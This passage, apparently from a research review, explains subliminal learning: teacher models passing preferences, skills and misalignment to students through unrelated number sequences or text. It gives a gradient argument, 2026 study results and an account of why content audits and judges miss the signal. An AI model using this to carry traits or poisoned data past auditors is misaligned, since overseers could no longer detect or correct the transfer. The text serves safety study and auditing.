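The student then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the data from the teacher contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B. Misalignment can spread from teacher to student in the same way.

A short calculation shows why this can happen when teacher and student start as the same model. Suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ record how the model's outputs on some input change with each parameter. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's (using squared error) changes the student's parameters by

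$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least never against it, whatever the input is about. The argument does not apply to a model with different parameters, because the direction $\Delta$ does not have the same meaning there.

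In most experiments, transfer is much weaker between different models, but it doesn't always disappear. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named it in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

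Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which shared properties matter, using small base models whose pretraining is fully documented. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. The last column gives the typical (median) increase in the animal's probability for those students:

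| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first row shows the strongest transfer, but every row shows more than chance would produce. Among pairs of models with different starting weights and data order, the largest increase was 61 points, so a particular pair can show a strong effect even when the average is low. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA, so LoRA alone doesn't explain the effect.

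Skills, like preferences, can pass from teacher to student through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered general instructions from Alpaca. Students built on the same base model and trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

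### Why content counts miss the signal

An auditor who searches the number sequences for the word "cat" will find nothing, and a judge that reads them will find nothing objectionable. At least part of the signal is in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies in the numbers written by biased teachers, then generated random sequences with the same frequencies but no other pattern. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

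Counting could therefore reveal that such a dataset is unusual, but only if the auditor has numbers written by the unbiased model for comparison. Even then, the auditor could not tell from the counts whether the student will come to prefer elephants or to give harmful answers. The Data2Behavior forecasts, which use activations, detected hidden preferences for pandas and Ronald Reagan, but badly underestimated the preference for Reagan.

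Someone with access to the teacher can better predict which traits will transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tests whether adding the teacher's direction for a trait to a model's activations makes the model show that trait. Traits that passed this test tended to transfer more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.752). Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed it and did not transfer. Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, this kind of test added little to the simpler one of measuring how strongly the teacher shows the preference.

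Recording which model wrote each response is therefore useful in a safety audit. GPT-4o wrote many of the refusals in Tülu 3's training data, but Tülu 3 is built on Llama, so subliminal transfer between them should usually be weak. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base. A low share of suspicious examples doesn't guarantee safety either, since even a small number of poisoned documents can sometimes change a model's behaviour.

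Some training methods leave almost no text to audit. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each possible next token. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way on continuations of ordinary documents, the teacher's favourite animal still transferred. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing the animal names from the calculation greatly reduced but did not eliminate the transfer.
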